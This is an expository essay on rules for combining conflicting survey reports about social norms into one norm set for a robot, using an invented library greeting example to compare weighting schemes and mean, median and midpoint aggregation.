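# Rules for combining conflicting norm reports from different groups into one norm set for a robot

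## What norm reports contain and what a combining rule must do

Robots increasingly work in places such as hospitals, shops and libraries, where people expect newcomers to behave in certain ways. To learn these expectations, designers usually describe or show a picture of a situation and ask people whether the robot must act, may act or must not act. Each answer is a norm report. The answers often conflict, and the robot can only do one thing at a time, so someone has to choose a combining rule, which is a procedure that turns the whole table of answers, called the profile, into one set of norms.

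The problem is much older than robotics. Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' judgments into coherent collective ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century.

### The parts of a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. The demand separates a norm from a habit. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but they do insist that others join the queue to order. So "would you like the robot to greet you?" is a question about preferences, while "should the robot greet people here?" is about norms.

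A norm report has four parts. The behaviour is what the robot might do, such as greeting someone aloud. The context is where and when, and it matters a great deal, since a greeting at the front door and the same greeting in a reading room fall under different norms. The deontic status is the category that the norm gives to the behaviour: obligatory, optional or forbidden. "Permissible" means not forbidden, so it covers both obligatory and optional behaviour. (Writers on norms also use "permitted" for the optional category alone, which causes some confusion.)

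Strength is how firmly the respondent holds the view. Older formal work on norms mostly left it out, but *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) measures it on a scale from -1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The library example below uses this scale, stretched to run from -3 (must not) to +3 (must).

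There is decent evidence that people think in such grades. In four studies, Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* had English speakers rank and rate words for norms, and the speakers largely agreed on the order. The final scale has five steps for prescriptions ("suggested", "encouraged", "called for", "expected" and "required") and five for prohibitions, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle leaves open whether the steps are equal in size, which matters for any rule that adds strengths.

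Status and strength do not always match. "Suggested" is on the prescribing side of Malle's scale, but a person who ignores a suggestion breaks no obligation. A designer who needs a plain category therefore has to decide how far from zero a report must be before it stops meaning "optional".

### How surveys collect reports

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) describes two simple experiments that use the method. In the first, 100 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at four photographs of everyday scenes such as a library or a boardroom. They typed the actions that people are allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. A companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*,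 adds that each person answered the same one of these three questions for every picture and had 60 seconds per picture. For the library, 84% of those asked what is allowed typed "reading" and 68% typed "studying", but only 32% typed "being quiet".

Free lists like these understate agreement, because people leave out things they would accept at once if someone named them. In the second experiment, 360 people therefore judged 14 actions per scene with a yes or a no. Seven were the actions that people in the first experiment had typed most often for that scene. The other seven came from different scenes. The library list included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant). On the permission question, people said yes to the library's own actions 99% of the time and to the imported ones 43% of the time.

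The second experiment recorded each person's answers as a string of fourteen entries, each a one, a zero or a missing answer. All respondents counted equally. The researchers ran a learning algorithm over these strings, but the data can be summarized as the share of respondents who gave each answer. Everyone said that reading is permitted in the library, 91% said that walking is, and 42% said that talking is.

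A 42% share of yes answers does not determine whether a robot may talk in a library until someone decides what share is enough. The respondents were online workers looking at a photograph, and nothing links the yes answers to people who study in libraries or the no answers to people who only drop in. Norms can also depend on a person's role. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, gave respondents a role before the free-listing question because a waiter and a customer are subject to different norms in the same restaurant.

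The wording of the question also limits what a report contains. A "yes" to "are you allowed to do this here?" could mean the action is obligatory or optional, and a "no" to "are you supposed to do this here?" could mean it is optional or forbidden. Since each person answered only one kind of question, many answers narrow the deontic status to two possibilities without settling it. Questions about prohibition also seem to distinguish a scene's own norms from imported ones less clearly than other questions do. In the 2021 study, people said "yes, prescribed" to 95% of a scene's own prescriptions and 51% of the imported ones, but for prohibitions the figures were 83% and 68%.

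Other surveys use different formats. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) draws on a survey that crossed 37 behaviours with 15 situations and collected about 40 ratings for each pair, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Appropriateness ratings do not distinguish optional actions from obligatory ones. Reading in a library, for example, is extremely appropriate but not required. The survey's median standard error of 0.32 means that 40 ratings estimate the average fairly well, but it also implies that individual ratings typically spread by about two points around that average. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a Chinese-language questionnaire about companion robots, separates the actions a respondent finds acceptable from the one that should come first. Someone might accept both a greeting and silence and still put the greeting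 first.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues treat survey results as only a "Starting Norm Base", which people in the community then correct as they watch what the robot proposes to do. This approach seems right, but the robot still needs an initial set of norms.

### The library robot

A robot stands in the entrance hall of a public library and could greet each visitor aloud. The library asks 100 people whether the robot should greet everyone who comes in or refrain from doing so, and how strongly they hold that view.

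| Group | Respondents | Report | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day visitors | 55 | +1 | A greeting would be a good thing, mildly |
| Students | 30 | -3 | The robot must not greet aloud |
| Staff | 15 | 0 | Neither |

The numbers are invented and simpler than those from any real survey, because everyone in a group gives the same answer. The groups disagree only with each other, with many people holding a mild view and fewer holding a firm, conflicting one. If a rule yields no norm, the robot stays silent, which is its default.

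If the library asked yes-or-no questions, the same profile would produce different counts depending on the question. If it asked whether the robot is allowed to greet, 70 people would say yes. If it asked whether the robot should greet, 55 would, assuming a mild +1 is enough for a yes. If it asked whether greeting is forbidden, 30 would. None of these counts shows that the students feel more strongly than the day visitors do.

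### Evidence of one norm, or claims on a shared place

The disagreement between the students and the day visitors can be read in two ways. On the evidence reading, the library already has a norm about noise in the hall, and each respondent has learned it imperfectly. Their reports are noisy measurements of that norm, and the combining rule should recover it. On the claims reading, there is no hidden norm to recover. The students study near the door and a greeting every minute breaks their concentration, while the day visitors like a welcome. Both groups are right about their own situation, and each report is a claim about how a shared place should work.

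Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) make the same distinction for elections in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. Votes may be noisy estimates of which candidate is really better, or preferences that the election must find a compromise among. In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List similarly classifies the two best-known defences of majority rule as "epistemic", concerning reliable decisions, or "procedural", concerning desirable features of the procedure itself.

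People who build datasets of robot norms mostly work as if the evidence reading were true. *RobotEQ* (2026) selected the seven most reliable annotators from a larger pool, then had three annotators judge each robot behaviour and used the majority label. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) went further, removing annotators whose agreement with the others fell below the group average and leaving out actions on which the remaining annotators did not largely agree.

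Screening out respondents who agree with the others less than average is routine data cleaning if every action has a correct label, but if the disagreement is real, it removes people for holding a different view. Suppose the library screened its 100 respondents this way on the greeting question alone. Each day visitor gives the same answer as 54 others, each student as 29 and each staff member as 14, and the average is about 40. The screen would remove every student and staff member, leaving 55 day visitors who agree perfectly.

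There is some direct evidence that disagreement about robots is more than noise, because it can be partly predicted from who is giving the rating. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) used 9,238 ratings that 444 people gave to robot actions in simulated living rooms. They trained models to predict a rating from the scene, then trained the same models with the rater's identity added. Adding the rater's identity reduced the typical error from 1.26–1.31 to 1.09–1.13 and raised the correlation with the real ratings from about 0.3 to about 0.55.

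But the improved models also include a term for how generous each rater is, so some of the gain may come from differences in how people use the scale rather than in the norms they hold. A correlation of 0.55 also leaves much of the variation unexplained. Most real profiles probably contain both error and genuine differences in norms, but nobody has measured the proportions for the place where the robot will work.

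Which rules make sense depends on the reading. On the evidence reading, a designer should look for the norm that makes the reports most probable. Extra respondents help, better-informed respondents deserve more weight, and outliers can be discarded. On the claims reading, there is no true greeting norm to estimate, so asking more students does not bring the library closer to one, and anyone who discards a student's report owes that student a reason. The designer instead has to consider how much each group gives up and whether the groups could live with the compromise.

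Conitzer and Sandholm give a sharper test of whether a rule can be a best estimate of a hidden fact. Suppose the library surveys one batch of people in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the rule gives the same verdict on each batch. A best-estimate rule must then give that verdict on the combined batches, because the probability of all the reports is the morning's probability times the afternoon's, and an answer that maximises both factors also maximises their product. Some familiar voting rules fail this test, including the single transferable vote when it is used to pick one winner. That rule drops the weakest candidate each round and transfers that candidate's votes. Such a rule might still be a good way to settle competing claims, but it is hard to defend as a way to estimate a hidden fact.

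The test assumes that respondents err independently and follow the same pattern of error. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that without independence, every rule is a best estimate under some model of the errors, so calling a rule a best estimate would not distinguish it from any other. The library profile fits the independence assumption poorly, because thirty students who are all wrong in the same direction by the same amount would not be erring independently.

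Some rules fit both readings, though. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) distinguishes the search for a true ranking of the options from the search for the consensus closest to the ballots, which needs no true ranking. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) recounts that, under Condorcet's simple model of voter error, the most probable true ranking is the one that disagrees least with the voters. A designer who uses such a rule needs to know which justification they are relying on, because only the consensus one holds if the voters' disagreements turn out not to be errors.

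### Properties for judging a rule

Five properties are useful for comparing rules. Some are closely related to the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, which concern voters' rankings of options.

A combining rule *treats respondents alike* if swapping two people's answer sheets, such as a student's and a day visitor's, leaves the robot's norm unchanged. Only the number of people behind each answer counts, which rules out a dictator, a person whose report always decides. This property concerns individuals and can conflict with fairness between groups. If each group got one vote, a staff member would have more than three times the influence of a day visitor, because there are fewer staff.

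*Respecting unanimity* means that if all 100 people said the robot must not greet, the rule would have to forbid greeting. This can be hard to guarantee when a rule handles many linked norms at once. A slightly stronger version also covers people who agree on the direction but differ in strength. If every report is above zero, the rule should not forbid the behaviour.

The rule must give an answer for every possible profile, including ties and profiles that no one expected. A robot cannot abstain, because when a visitor walks in, it either speaks or does not. If the rule gives no norm, the robot follows its default, and whoever prefers the default gets their way without persuading anyone. In the library that would be the students, so a rule that often gives no answer is not neutral.

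A combining rule must produce a consistent norm set, meaning one the robot can follow in full at all times. Suppose the library adopts both "greet every visitor aloud" and "make no sound while someone is studying by the door". Each norm may have solid support, but the robot has to break one of them when a visitor walks in while a student is working there.

*No gain from misreporting.* Nobody should be able to get a result they like better by reporting something other than their real view. A day visitor whose honest answer is +1 might write +3 to pull the result towards a greeting. The students cannot do the same because they are already at the end of the scale. Groups can also coordinate, so it is worth checking how far a bloc of respondents could move the result, as well as a single person. Misreporting is also a problem when reports are treated as evidence, because exaggerations in the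 same direction do not cancel out as the number of respondents grows, whereas honest errors tend to.

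## Weighting people, groups and time spent in the space

Any rule that combines reports has to set how much each report counts. A plain average counts every answer sheet equally, so groups that filled in more sheets have more influence. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, object to a similar practice in the training of language models. Developers usually pool people's comparisons of pairs of answers anonymously, which can leave minorities with little influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues write a weight for each person into the formula, so that someone has to choose it openly.

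The effect of weighting is easiest to see on the mean strength, which is the sum of each report's strength times its weight, divided by the total weight. Whether a mean is a good way to reach a norm is a separate question. The table gives the weighted mean for the library's 100 reports under six weightings. The visitor records, hours and consistency scores behind the last three rows are hypothetical.

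| Weighting | Day visitors (+1) | Students (-3) | Staff (0) | Mean | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 55% | 30% | 15% | -0.35 | Large groups |
| One group, one vote | 33% | 33% | 33% | -0.67 | Small groups |
| Square root of group size | 44% | 33% | 23% | -0.54 | Small groups, less strongly |
| Corrected to all visitors | 80% | 15% | 5% | +0.35 | Groups that rarely answer surveys |
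| Hours in the building | 8% | 55% | 37% | -1.57 | Heavy users |
| Consistency of answers | 47% | 37% | 16% | -0.63 | Practised respondents |

Nobody changed an answer between rows, yet the mean runs from mild support for greeting to a fairly firm prohibition.

### One vote per person or per group

If each person has equal weight, the day visitors hold more than half the total, and the mean is negative only because the students feel three times as strongly. If each group has equal weight, each staff member counts for more than each day visitor, which is hard to defend to a day visitor who thinks of the survey as a vote. Equal group weights make more sense if the groups stand for different uses of the hall, because whether those uses can coexist then matters more than how many people use the hall in each way.

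*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used both individual decisions and countries as units. Its website asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The worldwide results pooled these decisions, so countries with many respondents dominated. To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, computed nine preference scores for each and clustered the countries with similar scores. Each country counted equally in the clustering, whether it had 101 respondents or 448,125, so a respondent in the smallest sample had over 4,000 times as much influence on the clusters as one in the largest.

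Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but the minimum of 100 is also a weighting, because it gives countries with fewer respondents a weight of zero. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* used three classic dilemmas from the same website and required at least 200 people per country who had answered all three. If the library required at least 20 respondents per group, the staff would be excluded and the equal-groups mean would move from -0.67 to -1.

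### The square-root rule

Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in 1946 for bodies in which each delegate casts one undivided vote for a whole group. Suppose each group decides its delegate's vote by majority. A member can change the result only if the others are evenly split. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to say yes or no, the chance of an even split in a group of N people is about √(2/(πN)), which is 21% for the 15 staff and 11% for the 55 day visitors. A member's influence over the delegate therefore falls as the group grows, but less than proportionally.

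Życzkowski, Slomczyński and Zastawniak (2006), in *Physics for fairer voting*, explain for the Council of the European Union that giving each delegate a voting power proportional to √N cancels this factor, so each citizen has the same influence on the final decision. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) adds that a delegate's power is not the same as the delegate's weight, and that the two match closely only if the Council also picks a suitable quota.

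The library meets neither of the rule's main conditions. If each group passes on its mean strength instead of a yes or a no, a member who changes their own report moves that mean by 1/N of the change. Giving each member equal influence then requires making each group's weight proportional to N, which is one person, one vote.

The students also don't answer independently of each other. Kirsch, in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, defines a group's fair weight as the one that keeps the delegates' vote as close as possible to the popular vote, and proves that this weight equals the expected margin between the two sides within the group. If members vote independently, the margin grows with √N. If they share a belief that is equally strong in big and small groups, it grows with N. If the library's groups were as unanimous on every question as they are about greeting, their margins would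 be 55, 30 and 15, so Kirsch's formula would also give each person equal weight. If shared beliefs weaken as groups grow, the margin grows at a rate between √N and N.

### Correcting the sample

The 100 people who answered may not resemble the people who use the library. Suppose its records show that 80% of users are day visitors, 15% students and 5% staff. The standard correction, post-stratification, weights each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A day visitor gets a weight of 0.80/0.55, or about 1.45, a student 0.5 and a staff member 0.33. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same idea to text labelling by copying the labels of under-represented annotators until the dataset matches the target population's proportions.

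The mean becomes +0.35, which still gives each person one vote but counts all users. So the designer has to decide which population matters. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its American sample towards people who use AI assistants, since the survey screened out everyone else. The library might prefer to count all the residents it serves, including those who never come. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does not weight by country size when it compares people's survey answers with AI-generated ones, because weighting would turn its equal country samples into a claim about Europe's population.

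Correcting the sample with weights also reduces precision. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measure this loss with the design effect, which is the sum over groups of each group's squared population share divided by its sample share. For the library it is about 1.26, so the 100 reports are as informative as about 80 from a well-balanced sample. The loss grows steeply when a group is scarce in the sample. If students were 30% of users but only two of the 100 respondents, the design effect would be 5, and the weighted result would depend heavily on those two people. Weighting cannot account for a group that nobody sampled, such as people who have already stopped coming to the library because the hall is too noisy.

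Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, took a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers and designed a lottery over panels of 145 raters who matched US population quotas on seven attributes, such as age and religion. They trained some models on one panel drawn by the lottery, some on all the data with each rater weighted by their chance of selection, and some on the unweighted data. They then compared the models against 75 principles that a separate representative US panel had produced. The models trained on the single panel did best, followed by those trained on the weighted data. Since the quotas and the principles both aimed at the US public, this shows that weighting can move a model towards a chosen population, but not that the US public was the right one to choose.

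Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models simulate the answers of demographic groups to survey questions, then combined the groups and compared the result with real surveys from 131 countries. Equal weights came closest overall, slightly ahead of population weights. Average distances from the real surveys were about 0.24 to 0.33, and the gap was at most 0.008. The simulations tended to be less accurate for groups with larger weights, which helps explain the result. The study is therefore weak evidence for equal weights when the reports come from real people.

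### Time spent and consistency

If day visitors spend half an hour a day in the library, students six hours and staff eight, weighting by hours gives day visitors 8% of the influence and produces a mean of about -1.57. A good argument for this weighting is that a day visitor hears one greeting on the way in, while a student near the door hears everyone's.

But people stay longer in places whose norms suit them, so weighting by hours tends to protect whatever the current regulars like. If the robot's greetings drove the students out, their weight would fall, and the next survey would show less opposition to the greetings. Staff are also there because it is their job, which seems to give them a different kind of claim from a student's.

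A library can accidentally weight people by time spent in the building if it surveys whoever is there at randomly chosen moments, when a student is twelve times as likely to be present as a day visitor. Websites can similarly give more weight to frequent users. People could play as many 13-scenario sessions of the Moral Machine as they liked, so Awad and colleagues describe a cleaner version of their analysis that keeps only each person's first complete session. Sana and colleagues divide each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater made, and call the result "one person, one voice".

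Weights can also reflect how consistently a respondent answers. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, asked ten people which of five robot actions they preferred in each of 1,800 scenes, and secretly repeated 20 of the scenes. Each person's weight is the share of their decisions to select or leave out an action that were the same both times. Unlike weighting people by how far they agree with others, this gives full weight to someone with unusual but stable views. Zhang and colleagues use the weights only to average AI models' scores across the ten participants, not to merge the participants' preferences.

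These weights span a narrower range than they appear to, because random answers would get a weight of about 0.5. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, and someone who ticked boxes at random at that rate would repeat about half their decisions by chance. Someone who always ticked the first box would get a weight of 1.

Weighting norm reports by consistency would probably favour people with firm views as well as practised respondents. A day visitor who mildly likes greetings might well tick "neither" next week, while a student who can't concentrate will give the same answer again. If day visitors scored 0.7 for consistency, students 1 and staff 0.9, the mean would move from -0.35 to -0.63. The students' reports already reflect how strongly they feel, so this rule would partly count that strength twice.

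### Who draws the groups

Under equal-groups weighting, whoever defines the groups has a lot of power over the result. If the library splits the students into undergraduates and postgraduates, there are four groups and the mean falls from -0.67 to -1.25. If it instead splits the day visitors into four age bands, there are six groups and the mean rises to +0.17, which reverses the result. Square-root weights reduce the problem but do not remove it. Splitting any group into equal halves raises its total weight by 41%, and splitting the students this way moves the mean from -0.54 to -0.83.

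Splitting a group in two leaves the result unchanged only if the weights of the halves add up to the weight of the whole. This holds when each person counts equally, or when groups are weighted by hours or population share. Under any other scheme, a faction gains by presenting itself as several communities, so the library should fix its groups before anyone sees the reports and check whether another plausible division would change the answer. It should take the same care in deciding who counts as local, which matters for local majority rules.

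Software sometimes defines the groups. Wu and colleagues' system always groups people by age and gender, and a language model selects the other attributes for each question and removes combinations it classifies as implausible.

People can also belong to more than one group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual formula, which multiplies each group's answers by its population share and adds the results, requires groups that don't overlap and together cover everyone. Suppose five of the 30 students work evening shifts at the desk. Counting them in both groups gives them two votes each. Splitting their weight between the groups avoids this but assumes that they are half student and half staff. Treating them as a fourth group would give five people a quarter of the influence under equal-groups weighting. Sana and colleagues set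 quotas for one attribute at a time, which avoids tiny combined groups but doesn't guarantee that any particular combination is well represented.

### How pooling can reverse every group's view

Suppose the library is also considering a silent wave, and each respondent is asked about only one of the two behaviours. The greeting question runs mostly in the mornings, when day visitors come, and the wave question runs mostly in the evenings, when students come.

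| Group | Asked about greeting | Mean report | Asked about waving | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day visitors | 45 | +1 | 10 | +2 |
| Students | 5 | -3 | 25 | -2 |
| Staff | 5 | 0 | 10 | +1 |
| Everyone pooled | 55 | +0.55 | 45 | -0.44 |

Every group rates the wave one point higher than the greeting, but the greeting's pooled mean is about one point higher than the wave's. This is Simpson's paradox. It arises because the groups have different weights in the two pooled means. Students gave 9% of the answers about greeting and 56% of those about waving.

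Using the same weights for both behaviours prevents the reversal. With weights of 55%, 30% and 15%, the greeting scores -0.35 and the wave +0.65. Any other fixed weights would also put the wave one point ahead, because each of the three groups rates it one point higher than the greeting. Choosing whether to weight people equally or groups equally can still change whether the robot waves, but it can't make the greeting score higher than the wave.

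Awad and colleagues' site showed scenes without crossing signals more often than scenes with them. This would have biased their estimates of other effects, so they weighted each observation by the inverse of its probability under the study design.

A model can get the overall figure right and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size in which 80% and 20% of people prefer an option. A model that predicts 20% and 80% gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A library that checked its robot only against the pooled figure would not notice these errors.

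## Averaging the strength of reports

Even when every respondent counts equally, the choice of average can change the library's result about as much as the weights do. The mean, the median and the midpoint between the two most extreme reports belong to one family of rules, which differ only in one number, p.

### One family of averages

The procedure starts with a candidate strength x for the norm. It takes the distance between x and each person's report, raises each distance to the power p and adds up the results. The combined norm is the x that makes this total smallest:

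minimise Σ |x − rᵢ|ᵖ, where rᵢ is respondent i's report.

With p = 1, the total is the sum of the distances. At x = +1, the 30 students are four steps away and the 15 staff are one step away, so the total is 135. Moving x slightly towards zero brings it closer to 45 people and takes it further from 55, so the total goes up. The best x is therefore +1, the median, which is the middle report when all 100 are listed in order.

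With p = 2, a person four steps away adds sixteen times as much to the total as a person one step away. The total is smallest at the mean, -0.35, where the students' distances below it add up to 79.5, the same as the combined distances of the day visitors and staff above it.

As p grows, the largest distance dominates the total, and in the limit only that distance matters. The best x is then -1, halfway between the most extreme reports, -3 and +1.

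| p | Combined strength | Distance to day visitors | Distance to students | Sum of all 100 distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | +1 | 0 | 4 | 135 |
| 1.5 | +0.02 | 0.98 | 3.02 | 145 |
| 2 (mean) | -0.35 | 1.35 | 2.65 | 159 |
| 3 | -0.68 | 1.68 | 2.32 | 172 |
| 10 | -0.93 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 182 |
| ∞ (midpoint) | -1 | 2 | 2 | 185 |

The library has a mild norm in favour of greeting when p is below about 1.55 and a mild norm against it when p is above that.

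Headcounts matter less as p rises. If we leave out the staff, who have little effect at high p, the best x satisfies (1 − x)/(3 + x) = (30/55)^(1/(p−1)), where the left side is the distance to the day visitors divided by the distance to the students. At p = 2 the right side is about 0.55, so the norm is closer to the day visitors, the larger group. As p increases, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the right side approaches 1 whatever the headcounts, so the norm moves towards the point equally far from both groups.

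The median favours a cohesive majority. If more than half of the respondents report the same strength, that strength is the median whatever the others report, so the median here is +1 whether the students find a greeting slightly annoying or cannot work at all. The mean favours people with extreme reports, since each student lowers it three times as much as a day visitor raises it. The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest reports, so one person can change it. If 29 of the 30 students changed their answer to 0, the median would still be +1 and the mean would rise to +0.52, but the midpoint would stay at -1 because of the one remaining student.

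The median can also change abruptly. If four day visitors switched from +1 to 0, it would stay at +1, but if six switched, it would drop to 0. If exactly five switched, any strength between 0 and +1 would be a median, and the library would need a rule for choosing one. The mean would fall by 0.01 for each visitor who switched.

### From utilitarian to egalitarian

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, call p the "ethical principle" of the combination, following earlier work on social choice by González-Pachón and Romero. At p = 1 the rule minimises the total distance between people and the norm, which they read as utilitarian. At p = ∞ it minimises the distance of the person furthest from the norm, which they read as egalitarian, in line with John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Values in between balance the two concerns. Bargaining rules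 address the same tension, but they start from what each group would get without an agreement.

The researchers tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They treated the share of each country's people who consider religion important as that country's reported preference for religiosity over permissiveness. With equal weights, the combined preference for religiosity rose from 0.504 at p = 1 to 0.58 at p = ∞. With countries weighted by population, it was 0.444 at p = 1, which puts permissiveness ahead, and again 0.58 at p = ∞.

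The weights have no effect at p = ∞ because only the largest distance counts, however few people are at that distance. The figure of 0.58 is halfway between the two most extreme countries, Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, and the other 32 countries had no influence on it. A designer who chooses the midpoint therefore avoids the argument about how to weight the groups, but the result depends only on the two most extreme reports. In the library, the midpoint is -1 under any weights above zero, whereas the weighted median can be +1, 0 or -3 depending on whether people, groups or hours in the building count equally.

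In *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues applied the family of rules to data from 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy. The data paired each of five values with each of six policy options. For each resident, a pair was marked one if the resident saw the value as relevant to the option and zero if not. At p = 1 every combined entry was zero, because no pair was marked one for a majority of residents. At p = 2 each entry was the share of residents who saw the value as relevant to the option. The largest was 45.2%, for leadership and the option in which the municipality takes the lead. At p = ∞ every entry was 0.5.

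With yes-or-no reports, any disagreement gives a midpoint of 0.5. For each pairing here, at least one resident made the link and at least one did not, so every midpoint was 0.5. If the library asked 100 people whether the robot is allowed to greet, a single dissenter would give the same midpoint as an even split. The egalitarian end of the family is informative only when reports are graded, and even then it depends on just the highest and lowest reports.

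The word "utilitarian" can also describe either the median or the mean. If each step away from a person's view annoys them equally, the median minimises total annoyance. If annoyance grows with the square of the distance, the mean does. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, call the mean utilitarian for a different reason. They average the weights that people put on the goals of a heart-transplant system, such as years of life gained. Each person's satisfaction with a policy is a weighted sum of how well it does on each goal, so scoring the policy with the averaged weights gives exactly the average satisfaction. The library survey did not ask how fast a student's annoyance grows as the robot departs from the student's view, so we cannot tell from it whether the median or the mean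 is utilitarian there.

A designer also has to distinguish costs from satisfaction scores. *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (2025), which is about where to put something that people would rather live far from, defines the family for both. With costs, p = ∞ protects the worst-off person. With satisfaction scores, p = ∞ serves the best-off person, and protecting the worst-off requires p = −∞. A designer who scored the library's respondents by satisfaction and set p to ∞ would get a tie between −3, 0 and +1, because each completely satisfies at least one respondent.

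### What the mean takes for granted

Taking the mean adds one person's -3 to another person's +1, which assumes that a step on the scale means the same thing for everyone and at every point. Malle's work on norm strength left open whether the steps are equal in size. In the library, if a student's "must not" equalled less than about 1.83 day-visitor steps, rather than three, the mean would be positive and the robot would have a weak reason to greet.

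The median requires fewer assumptions about the scale than the mean. If the library renumbered the scale for everyone but kept the answers in the same order, the same respondents would still be in the middle. But finding the median still means comparing different people's answers to put them in order.

People also use rating scales differently, even when they hold the same view. Some prefer the ends of the scale, and some tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. These habits, which survey researchers call response styles, vary between countries as well as between individuals, so they can be mistaken for differences in norms between cultures.

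The median is robust to exaggerated answers but not to habitual agreement, at least when the majority's view is close to neutral. Suppose the students come from a place where people readily choose the ends of a scale, and their -3 corresponds to a day visitor's -1.5. Correcting for this moves the mean from -0.35 to +0.10 and leaves the median at +1. Suppose instead that the day visitors say +1 only out of politeness to the person asking, and their real view is 0. Correcting for this lowers the median to 0 and the mean to -0.90.

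One remedy is to give everyone the same total weight to divide among the goals. Zilberstein and colleagues did this in effect. Each of their 26 participants ended up with six non-negative weights that add up to one, so nobody could put a high weight on every goal. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained per donor heart and 0.04 for how far hearts travel. Participants differed more on some goals than the average suggests. The weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

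The researchers then trained an allocation policy that reached 95% of the best achievable score on the averaged weights, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A participant whose weights are far from the average might rank the two policies differently.

Giving everyone the same budget still leaves a choice of how to measure it. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires one normalisation for everybody. Suppose one person puts all their weight on a single goal and another splits theirs evenly between that goal and a second one. If each person's weights add up to one, the first goal gets 75% of the averaged weight. If the squares of the weights add up to one instead, it gets about 71%, because the second person's weights then have a larger total.

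### Rating habits and different norms

In Ozbey and colleagues' study of robots in living rooms, giving the models information about who was rating raised their correlation with individual ratings from about 0.3 to about 0.55. The share of variation the models accounted for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from under a tenth to roughly three tenths.

Some of this gain may come from the models' offset for each rater's general tendency to rate high or low. But each prediction also includes a personal profile that interacts with the scene and the action, so it can capture someone who objects to vacuuming near guests but likes being brought drinks. Ozbey and colleagues report results only for the two together. Testing a version with the offset alone would show how much it contributes, and any further gain from adding the profile would be better evidence that raters' norms differ.

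Such a test still wouldn't settle the question, because consistently high or low ratings can reflect a real view. Someone who thinks robots should mostly keep out of living rooms will rate every action low, and subtracting their personal average would erase that view. A library could learn more by asking everyone to rate a few behaviours on which nearly everyone agrees, such as shouting at a sleeping child. If some people rate even these more mildly than others do, the difference is probably a habit in how they use the scale.

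The pattern also depends on the behaviour. The researchers ran the same comparison on robot navigation scenes with 12 raters, who gave about 770 ratings each on average. The scene alone gave correlations of 0.90 to 0.92, and adding the rater's identity raised them to only 0.92 to 0.94. People seem to agree much more about how a robot should move around them than about what it should do in a living room, though 12 raters are too few to say much about groups.

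The living-room scenes had only about three ratings each, so a plain mean also depends heavily on who was asked. If single ratings scatter around a scene's typical rating by about 1.27, roughly the error of the models without identity, the mean of three is typically off by about 0.73. If one scene gets two generous raters and another gets two strict ones, the first can look more acceptable even when each rater would have scored both scenes the same.

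### Norms that nobody holds

No respondent in the library reported -0.35, and the number is little use as an instruction because a robot can't partly refrain from greeting. The designer has to turn it into a deontic status, and the result depends on the cut-off. If anything between -0.5 and +0.5 counts as optional, the robot may greet or not, which is the view of only the 15 staff. If anything below zero counts as forbidden, the robot must not greet, which is the students' view.

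The problem is worst when opinion is split. If 50 people said the robot must greet and 50 said it must not, the mean would be 0, the score for indifference, even though everyone has a strong view. The median doesn't help, since every strength from -3 to +3 is equally good at p = 1.

Whether it is a fault for the average to match nobody's answer depends on why the library is averaging. If the reports are evidence of one norm, it is not a fault, just as the best estimate of a table's length may match none of the measurements. If they are competing claims, a compromise that nobody asked for needs another defence, for example that everyone can accept it. That defence works better for behaviours that come in degrees. The robot can greet people at half the volume, which might satisfy both groups, so the library would do better to ask about volume than to average answers about whether to greet at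 all.

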